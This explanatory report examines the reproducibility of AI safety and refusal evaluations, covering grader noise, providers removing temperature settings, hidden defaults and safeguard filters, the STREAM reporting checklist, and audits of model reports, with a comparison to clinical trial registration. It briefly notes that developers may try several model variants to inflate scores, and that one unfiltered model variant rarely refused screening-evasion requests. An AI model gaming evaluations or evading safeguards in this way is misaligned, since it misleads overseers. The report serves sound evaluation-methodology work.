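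A grader's error may also vary with the model being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an ICML 2026 paper, checked safety graders against 6,642 human-verified labels. It found that the usual ways of validating a grader don't account for differences in how models write or for how attacks distort their answers. A grader that is accurate on one model's answers could therefore be too lenient on another's, which would distort a safety comparison between the two.

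### When the temperature control is gone

The standard advice for reducing grader noise is to set the temperature to 0, but some leading models no longer allow this. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped the setting. Anthropic's migration guide confirms that from Opus 4.7 on, including Opus 5, any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already stopped developers from setting both temperature and top-p. The guide also says that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

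Other providers have similar restrictions. GPT-5 models accept only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user quotes in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature only when its reasoning effort is "none". *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of 0. That study used the providers' defaults for all its models and lists this as a limit on reproducibility.

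OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7 without returning an error that would alert the tester. Until June 22, 2026, it also ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. A tester who requested low effort through that setting and reported it would have published the wrong configuration.

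The RefusalBench study gives a temperature of 0.7 for all 19 of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7, but by Anthropic's account, Opus 4.7 can't have run at that setting. The stated configuration therefore can't be relied on without checking, although the discrepancy probably had little effect on the model's score, since its refusals came from filters around the model.

Losing control of temperature has some benefits for reproducibility. Two teams that test Opus 5 can't get different refusal rates because one chose temperature 0 and the other 1.0, and both measure the model under the setting that users get. But they can't check whether a result holds at other temperatures, or tell if the provider changes its hidden default.

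Testers can still describe the rest of the configuration, and a study of AI counseling, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, shows how. Its table of settings for four graders lists the temperature as "Not explicitly set; provider default used" for three of them and as not exposed by the software for the fourth. It also gives the reasoning effort, the time limits, the dates of the runs and the number of repeats. For a safety test on a model without a temperature control, a comparable entry would contain:

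- the exact model ID, the dates of the test and any intermediary service
- the words "temperature not adjustable" or "provider default", in place of a blank
- the reasoning setting, the effort level and the limit on tokens
- whether refused requests went to another model
- the number of samples per item, with the counts for each item

The last entry partly makes up for the missing temperature, because ten answers per prompt show how much the model's behavior varies at the hidden value.

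*Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on AI-graded evaluations and wargames, proposes a similar list for graders. The list includes the grader's version, provider, temperature, token limit, retry policy and treatment of unreadable verdicts, as well as the share of rulings that change under a grader from another developer. The paper lists its own graders' temperature and reasoning as "at provider defaults, not recorded", which is of limited use because defaults change.

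### Defaults and hosted models that change

A developer who reruns an unchanged test script on each new Claude model will compare models under different settings. If a request didn't mention thinking (reasoning before the answer), Opus 4.8 ran without it. Opus 5 runs the same request with thinking, and developers can't turn thinking off on Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default effort level also fell from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. In Claude Code, its coding tool, Anthropic raised the default to "xhigh" when it launched Opus 4.7, but the default for Opus 5 is high.

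Reporting the name of the effort level only partly solves the problem, because Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. Average tokens per answer would be a better basis for comparison. Length limits also work differently now, because the maximum covers thinking and answer together. A 512-token limit, as in Larsen's test, could now cut off an answer that would previously have fit.

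Safety filters are another hidden part of the serving system. Opus 5 has one that blocks some requests about cyberattacks, and Opus 5.5 has a second for biology. Customers can choose to have another model answer blocked requests, as happened in the outside tests of Claude Fable 5. When a filter blocks a request, the reply includes a refusal code and the policy area, so testers can count blocked requests separately from refusals the model wrote itself.

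Hosted models also change or disappear. OpenAI offers dated versions, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, and names ending in "latest" that can point to different versions over time. A result for a "latest" name is hard to interpret without the test date. OpenAI plans to shut down even the dated gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on April 1, 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name, and outside testers will then be unable to repeat any result for it. Anthropic gives its recent models fixed IDs without dates, such as claude-opus-5. A fixed ID identifies the model, but a provider could still change the filters, numerical precision or serving software used with it.

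Outsiders can detect a silent change only by repeating the same test at intervals, and small changes are easy to miss. With 200 prompts and one sample each, as in the earlier example, a real change of less than about four points would usually look like chance variation.

Testers may change graders too, even within one study. The study of financial texts used Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 to grade sixteen models and Opus 4.8, which doesn't accept that setting, to grade four others. When the team regraded 100 answers with independent graders, agreement was 89% to 94%. That suggests the switch did little harm overall, though it could still change the ranking of two models with close scores.

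### The sources in order of measured size

The studies used different models and tests and counted flips in different ways, so the order below is more reliable than the exact figures.

| Source of variation | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader or scoring program | 11% of refusal labels, and 3.8 points on one model's refusal rate (Larsen); 44% of verdicts on agents (*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*) |
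| Grader noise at temperature 1.0 | Flip rates of 13% to 14% on general questions (*The Coin Flip Judge?*); 0.4% to 3.6% of pairs of identical answers in a refusal test (Larsen) |
| Grader noise at temperature 0 | Flip rates of 3% to 8% on general questions (*The Coin Flip Judge?*) |
| Batching | About 0.16% of labels after a manual check; up to 2.4% for the most sensitive of 15 models before one (Kadadekar) |

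The gap between the top and bottom of the table is wider for overall scores than for single labels. Grader noise, batch effects and flips between seeds partly cancel out in an overall score, but a stricter grader moves most of the disputed labels in the same direction, and a larger test does not correct that shift. Readers of a published refusal rate therefore need the grader's name and instructions more than the seed or batch size.

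The table omits hidden defaults and silent changes to hosted models because these studies don't measure their effect on safety scores. The effect could be small for refusals of plainly harmful requests, where leading models rarely vary, but on dangerous-capability tests it could exceed every effect in the table. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking results depended heavily on how many tokens the agent could use, and changing the default effort setting changes how many tokens a model uses.

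## What published safety reports disclose about sampling

Audits of published results suggest that developers seldom state the number of attempts, the token limit and the grader behind a safety score, though doing so would take only two or three sentences. In one large database of AI test results, about 94% of entries do not report the temperature and 96% do not report a limit on the length of answers. Three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 did not fully describe how the company had prompted and sampled its model.

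### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. A developer earns half a point on a criterion for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for also giving further details. The checklist covers capability benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), so it does not cover refusal tests.

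Sampling comes into five parts of the checklist:

| Subject | Minimum credit requires | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the answers | Prompting, tools and sampling strategy, such as best-of-N | Temperature and other sampling parameters; limits on tokens or time |
| Score | The most relevant statistic, such as a mean or maximum | A reason for choosing it |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs |
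| Grading by a model | The grader, its instructions and how it judged answers | Whether it graded answers more than once, and how testers combined the grades |
| Conclusions | The results that would have changed them | Whether the developer registered these in advance |

Best-of-N means drawing N answers and keeping the best one. It makes sense to include this in the minimum disclosure. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and testers keep the best of five answers, the model gets credit 83% of the time. No experiment on problem solving has found a comparable effect from ordinary changes in temperature.

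STREAM's treatment of the token limit is harder to defend, because a developer can omit the limit and still earn partial credit. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the limit made a very large difference to the results. It probably matters less for biology questions than for hacking tasks that take hours. But McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. A cybersecurity version ought to include the token limit in its minimum requirements.

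Safety reports should probably also state the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than the average. But the maximum rises with the number of runs, so it is hard to interpret without that number. In one of their worked examples, an invented model has a mean score of 47.3% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs would average about 52%, the best of ten about 60%, and the best of 100 about 68%.

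The same example has a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten gives the standard error, and two standard errors either side of the mean give exactly this interval. The interval therefore seems to cover variation between reruns of the same questions, but not error from the choice of questions. The criterion requires a report to state the confidence level but not which kind of error the interval covers. SecureBio's ±0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on virology questions would meet the criterion, and so would an interval many times as wide that accounted for the choice of questions.

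McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a model answer for the criterion on drawing answers. Their hypothetical testers draw five answers per question and keep the best, then try up to three more times on questions with low scores, with a limit of 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per answer. For the question with a 30% success rate, the extra tries would raise the chance of credit from 83% to about 94%, if rewording the prompt made no difference. The model answer doesn't give a temperature, although temperature is the criterion's own example of a sampling parameter.

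A developer that leaves out both the temperature and the number of runs loses at most one point, half a point on each of two criteria. The total score is therefore a poor indicator of whether anyone could repeat the test. The criterion on conclusions has a similar weakness. It requires a developer to disclose whether it registered its interpretation by filing a plan publicly or with a credible outside body before seeing the results. Read literally, the criterion gives full credit to a developer that discloses it did not.

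### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. The companies published their reports between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, so a low score doesn't mean that a company ignored it. Reed and colleagues chose comparatively detailed reports and found that some other companies had published too little to compare, so the results probably make the industry's reporting at the time look better than it was.

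For most tests, two of the researchers separately scored every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one person did this first round for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote where they couldn't agree. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

A report had to give all or most of the full-credit details to fully satisfy a criterion. A company could therefore have omitted the temperature and still earned full marks for describing how it sampled answers, provided it gave nearly all the other details, but no company did so.

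Reed and colleagues combined the three reports into a "Best Current Practice", which takes the highest rating that any test in any report achieved on each criterion. On this measure, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied and eight were fully satisfied. That is the score of an imaginary report assembled from the best parts of three real ones. Individual tests did considerably worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
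|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The two o3 rows show that a company can document one test more fully than another in the same report. OpenAI presumably had the same kind of information about both tests, so secrecy or cost is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

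The criterion on how testers drew answers was one of seven that no report satisfied. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports contain some basic information about prompting and tools, but they think readers need more to judge whether a result is close to a model's true ability or whether a more tailored attempt would have scored higher. OpenAI described its evaluations as a lower bound on what o3 could do. Without the number of attempts and the token limit, nobody outside the company can estimate how far below the true ability that bound might be.

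OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google DeepMind all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which makes their results easier to compare. Only Google DeepMind published labeled confidence intervals for it. Without a label, "±3" could mean one standard error or a 95% interval, and the first implies about twice as much uncertainty as the second. However, Google DeepMind left out human experts' scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both included.

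The question format also affected the apparent result on the virology test. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden real progress. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio's recommendation came out only after the o3 report, so this was hardly concealment. But a reader who relied on the two scores of 59% would have concluded that the newer model was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

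Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues criticize the lack of an example question, because the description doesn't show whether the test required recalling facts or planning. The test is also too small to measure performance precisely. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a standard error of almost nine percentage points as an estimate of performance on similar questions, so the 95% interval would extend about 17 points either way.

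No report set out which results would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither report explained how several results would combine. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, with freedom to revise it later. They don't ask for binding rules, since the science is young and companies may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole. The request seems modest, and meeting it would also make it harder to choose between a mean and an at-least-once rate after seeing both.

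### More than 100,000 published results

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines far more results in much less detail. Its system gathers published scores from test logs, leaderboards and community contributions, and automatically checks which supporting details were published with them. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the paper also gives 101,955) from 30 organizations. Most of the benchmarks measure general abilities.

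Under this check, an ordinary result needs only a reported temperature and maximum number of tokens to count as repeatable. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 93.9% lacked the temperature and 95.6% lacked the token limit. Only 1,763, or 3.5%, had everything the check required. The check does not cover seeds or hardware, so the share of results with a complete sampling configuration is at most 3.5%.

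Results for agents also had to include an evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but none included either. This is the most worrying finding in the audit, because limits on an agent's run can change its score more than any other setting researchers have measured.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside party had published a score. On average, outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields, while developers had filled in 0.0%. This comparison holds the model and the benchmark constant.

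Missing settings become a practical problem when two published scores disagree. Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences could be chance, because the check applies one threshold to every test and ignores sampling error. Others could come from different prompts, temperatures or token limits, but these settings are mostly unreported, so readers can't determine the cause.

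An empty field in the database doesn't prove that the tester never published the setting. A temperature given in a PDF footnote may have been lost as the result passed through a leaderboard into the database, and this could be especially common for developers' own results. The check may also penalize testers who couldn't set a temperature, since several leading models no longer accept one. The audit is probably a poor guide to the private refusal tests in model reports, because results reported only by the developer made up 0.8% of the safety benchmarks in the corpus, compared with 15.1% of the agent benchmarks.

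The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the details in a 28-field description, equivalent to three fields. Testers nearly always gave the score and its type, but the field for a link to a registered plan was filled in 0.0% of the time. Teams may still have had plans, since a team can write a plan without publishing it, or publish it without anyone adding the link to the database. But readers of this corpus have no link from a score to a plan they could check it against.

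### Model reports from 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, so their 2025 scores shouldn't be applied to 2026 reports. Some newer reporting practices directly concern sampling.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the change log, two days later it corrected the effort level reported for Fable 5's best performance on Vending-Bench, a test of general ability, from "max" to "high". Anyone who had tried to reproduce the best score from the original text would have used the wrong setting. The correction also shows that the highest effort level doesn't always produce the best score, so reporting "maximum effort" doesn't replace reporting the results at each level.

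The same change log corrects several figures that were labeled Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Such labeling errors matter more than they used to, because a low score on a hacking test could reflect the model's ability if the product was Mythos, or its safeguards if it was Fable.

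OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that inform the company's decisions from those that don't. It has sections for evaluations used to assess "High" and "Critical" capabilities, followed by one for "additional informational assessments". STREAM similarly requires developers to make clear when a test isn't central to their safety assessment. This separation makes it harder for developers to rely on whichever test came out well, but only if they sorted the tests before seeing the results.

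Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's exploratory tests, is an example of a small private test. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The effective sample may be even smaller, because results from the same academic are likely to resemble one another.

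Outside testing has become a regular part of these reports. The table of contents in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra lists alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organization. The Claude Fable 5.2 report includes a section on METR's findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Outside testers provide scores that the developer did not choose, which disclosure by the developer cannot provide.

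SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one model checkpoint with different safeguards. One early variant had its separate biological filters switched off, leaving only the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. It rarely refused the test requests about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards also refused all of them.

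So the refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra without filters" on this task was close to zero for one variant and 100% for the next. No experiment on temperature or seeds has produced a difference that large. A report on refusals should therefore give the exact variant and its safeguards before any sampling setting, and STREAM's minimum requirements include both. But even when the variant is known, the strength of the evidence from a result like "refused every request" still depends on the number of samples.

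### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have some good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A detailed biology question could help an attacker, and so could a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because later models may train on them. Bio-Probe works only if its experimental results stay secret, since a model that had read them could recall them instead of predicting them. Reed and colleagues add that some elicitation methods may be commercially valuable.

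These reasons mostly concern prompts, questions and attack methods. They give little justification for withholding the number of samples per item, the number of runs, the temperature or the type of interval. Knowing that a company drew ten answers per question at temperature 1.0 doesn't help anyone grow a virus or train on the questions. But reporting that an open model's refusals weaken at a certain temperature would give an attacker a hint, although anyone with the model could find this out by trying a few values. Disclosing a very large token budget might also reveal something about a company's methods or spending. I expect such cases to be rare, and a developer could name the setting it was withholding and explain why.

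Time is a more plausible obstacle. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many internal teams and outside testers contributing. SecureBio, for example, gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. On such a schedule, each additional run takes time from other tests, which can explain why a team made only a few runs. The schedule is a weaker explanation for leaving out the number of runs, because testers have to choose these settings before a test can start. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and they supply a three-page template.

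STREAM lets a developer rely on attestation for details that are genuinely sensitive. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement in the model report. The developer then loses no credit for leaving the details out. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for elicitation, with the outside body publicly confirming that the testers followed good practice.

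Attestation is reasonable for prompts and attack methods, where an expert's judgment is about the best the public can hope for. It works less well for numbers. A statement that testers followed good practice doesn't reveal whether a 30% success rate came from single attempts or from the best of ten, which a reader needs to know to compare the score with a threshold or with another model's score. Attestation also depends on the independence of whoever provides it. Outside testers need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and staff of METR and SecureBio, two obvious candidates for this work, helped write STREAM. Neither fact discredits their statements, but people without such ties can check a published number.

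### Undisclosed settings and badly chosen ones

An audit of documents can't show that an undisclosed setting was a bad choice. A company that omits the number of runs may have averaged twenty, and another may earn full credit for clearly describing a weak test, such as a small one run once with a low token limit. McCaslin and colleagues state that a developer can meet their standard with a highly flawed evaluation, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

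A detail missing from a model report may still have been published elsewhere. STREAM counts only what appears in the model report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper introducing the benchmark. The rule sensibly aims to give readers all the evidence in one place, but it makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. SecureBio, for example, describes its methods in a separate full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

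Audits can also err in the developer's favor, because a stated setting may be wrong. Both the impossible temperature in RefusalBench and the original effort level for Vending-Bench would have passed a check for completeness. Even a perfect description of the published run does not cover runs that the developer left out. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model on general-capability benchmarks to get better scores, and they consider similar behavior possible in future safety testing, where a checklist filled in after the test would not detect it.

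Finding out whether an omission mattered requires rerunning the test under settings the developer could plausibly have used. If the score barely changes, the omission was minor. A small change is more likely for obviously dangerous requests to leading models than for a hacking task with an unreported token limit.

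## What trial registration changed in medicine and psychology

A checklist that researchers fill in after a study can't reveal the results they left out. Medical researchers addressed this problem in clinical trials mainly through registration, which means filing a time-stamped plan before the results are known. Readers can then compare the plan with the published article. Psychologists adopted the practice later and usually call it preregistration. Registration has exposed many missing results and altered plans. It is less certain that it also prevents them, and this seems to depend on whether anyone checks the plan and acts on what they find.

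### Missing trials and switched outcomes

Of the outcomes a trial measures, such as deaths or blood pressure, the primary outcome is the one researchers choose in advance to judge the treatment. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 outcomes it is 64%. In outcome switching, the article presents a successful outcome as the primary one without disclosing the change, so readers will take it for a single test with a 5% error rate. Leaving disappointing trials unpublished misleads readers in a similar way.

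Researchers could measure both practices using records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants a drug approved must register its trials with the FDA, state in advance exactly how it will collect and analyze the data, and later submit the results of that analysis. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these records with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

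| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article gave a positive result instead | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journal articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. By the FDA's count, 51% of the trials were positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. In the 11 trials whose articles conflicted with the FDA's findings, the planned primary outcome had not reached statistical significance. Nine of those articles omitted it, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

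The FDA's files list trials whether or not they succeeded, so Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished ones directly. They couldn't tell whether companies withheld the articles or journals rejected them, and they studied only drugs that won approval.

The companies had registered all 74 trials, but only with the FDA. Unlike the agency, doctors who relied on journals therefore could not judge the drugs on all the evidence. For the eight oldest drugs, Turner's team worked from paper copies that colleagues had obtained under freedom-of-information law.

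*Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004) found similar problems outside drug approval. It compared published articles with the plans of 102 trials that ethics committees in two Danish districts had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. The comparison used the latest version of each plan, so formal amendments are unlikely to explain the differences. Of 49 researchers who answered a survey, 42 denied having unreported outcomes despite clear evidence that they had some, so asking researchers whether they reported everything is a poor substitute for seeing the plan.

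### What the rules require, and when

In 1997, the US Congress ordered a public registry for trials of drugs against serious or life-threatening conditions. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened to the public in February 2000, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov Background*. *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting* (Sheehan, 2008) gives the original registration deadline as 21 days after approval of the protocol, the full plan of a trial.

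Trial registration was still largely voluntary in 2004. That year, the 11 member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that they would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005, and gave ongoing trials until September 13 that year to register. It exempted early trials that mainly look for toxic effects. In *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), the editors adopted the World Health Organization's list of 20 required fields.

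A 2007 US law required more kinds of trials to register, required sponsors to submit summary results and side effects, and let the government fine those who didn't comply. Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials* (2019) lists these as the law's main changes.

The SPIRIT guidelines (first published in 2013) cover writing trial protocols, and the CONSORT guidelines (first published in 1996) cover reporting finished trials. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describe the 2025 versions.

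| Rule | What researchers disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' rule (2005) | 20 fields, including the treatment, the target number of participants, and the primary outcome with its time of measurement | Before the first participant enrolls |
| US law of 2007 | Registration details, then summary results and side effects | Registration within 21 days of the first enrollment; results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome |
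| SPIRIT 2025 | 34 items, including how each outcome will be measured and analyzed, and how missing data will be handled | Before an ethics committee reviews the protocol |
| CONSORT 2025 | 30 items, including important changes to the plan and the reasons for them | In the article |

All of these rules allow researchers to change their plans, and they may have good reasons to, for example if a measuring device proves unreliable. SPIRIT calls for a dated record of every amendment, and CONSORT calls for authors to separate the analyses they planned from those they added later, so readers can see the change and judge the reason.

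The 2025 versions also include items on where readers can find the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, and the data on individual participants. Chan and colleagues warn against using SPIRIT to grade a trial's quality, because a protocol can satisfy every item by fully describing a bad design.

Trial reports seem to be more complete where journals endorse CONSORT. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 checklist items. They add that this can't prove cause and effect. Journals that endorse a guideline may have had more careful editors and authors to begin with.

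### Results before and after registration

If researchers had been choosing favorable outcomes after seeing the data, registration should have made positive results rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered before publication, two (8%) showed such a benefit.

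Twelve of the later trials also reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If none of these were among the two successes, then 14 of the 25 teams (56%) could have claimed a benefit by choosing their outcome after seeing the results. That nearly matches the earlier success rate, which makes outcome switching a plausible explanation for many of the early successes but doesn't show that the early teams switched.

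According to Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, and only one of those 18 found a benefit. Most of these teams probably registered after they had begun enrolling patients. Registration can't have shaped the original design of these trials, though it may have discouraged the teams from switching outcomes when they wrote up their results.

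The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of arteries, which are usually easier to improve than survival. Only four of the later trials used such a measure as the primary outcome. But the success rate also fell among trials that judged the treatment by deaths or by events such as heart attacks, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterward.

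Other explanations are harder to rule out. Routine heart care improved over the period, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. NHLBI staff also became more directly involved in running trials. Because registration and year of publication coincide perfectly in these data, no analysis of them can separate the two. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't call the link causal.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) followed up the 2008 paper with *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, which examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of them not positive. Journals accurately reported seven of those 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journals overstated the newer drugs' advantage over placebo by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

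The follow-up's list of trials allows a closer test, because it gives each trial's public registry number, if it had one:

| The 15 trials that the FDA judged not positive | Accurate article | Misleading article | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

This is the pattern to expect if public registration makes a trial harder to hide. However, five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone, so decisions about that one drug could account for most of the difference. Both misleading accounts came from one article, which pooled two unsuccessful desvenlafaxine trials and led with a significant result from a different method of handling dropouts.

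The follow-up suggests that the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but acknowledges that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it even without them, since few drugs had been criticized as much for selective reporting as antidepressants.

### Late and vague registrations

Many researchers met the journal editors' rule late, loosely or not at all. One check covered 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from leading journals in 2008:

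| Registration | Trials |
|---|---|
| None | 89 (28%) |
| Only after the trial had ended | 45 (14%) |
| Primary outcome missing or unclear | 39 (12%) |
| Both late and unclear | 3 (1%) |
| Before the end, with a clear primary outcome | 147 (46%) |

The 147 trials counted as adequately registered had to meet a looser standard than the editors wanted, which was registration before the first patient enrolled. In 46 of the 147, the article's outcomes differed from the registered ones. The other 101 trials, 31% of the total, had both an adequate registration and a matching article. The effect of the change in outcomes was clear in 23 of the 46 trials, and in 19 of those it favored a statistically significant result.

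These figures measure how well researchers followed the rule, not what the same researchers would have done without it. The Danish study used full protocols, which are more detailed than registry entries and so reveal more changes. The fall from 62% in that study to 31% here therefore doesn't show that switching halved.

A vague registry entry can make a change impossible to detect. De Angelis and colleagues complained in 2005 that some companies had entered "investigational drug" in the registry field for the drug's name. An outcome such as "blood pressure" is also too vague, though less obviously. It could mean the upper or the lower reading, the final value or the change since the start, and the group's average or the share of patients who reached a target. With three possible measurement times, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible outcomes, and a researcher could report any of them without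 contradicting the registration. Researchers who follow SPIRIT close this gap by specifying the exact measurement, how it is expressed, how patients' results are combined, and when the measurement is taken.

### What happened when outsiders checked

A public plan is useful only if someone compares it with the article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. For each trial, the team looked for the outcomes that the researchers had specified before starting. If an article declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported.

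The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. That figure includes many minor outcomes, but 13 trials (19%) failed to report a planned primary outcome anywhere.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both had signed the 2004 statement that made registration a condition of publication. Some editors misunderstood CONSORT, the guideline they had endorsed, and several did not realize that it permits a change if the authors declare it.

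The project shows how common undeclared changes were in these journals, but not how many of them made a treatment look better. The team cites a review in which, across the eight studies that examined the question, about half of the trials that switched outcomes did so in a way that favored significant results. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, and few readers will take that long over an article they only want to use. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

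### Weak enforcement of the US law

The duty to report results under the 2007 law took effect in practice only for trials with results due after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science website that tracks compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly. The maximum fine is now $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. A sponsor one year late could owe about $5.5 million.

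In practice, the risk of a fine is small. By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. A formal notice gives the recipient 30 days to act before the FDA can seek a fine. The 2022 antidepressant study put the fines the government could have collected but had not at more than $5 billion.

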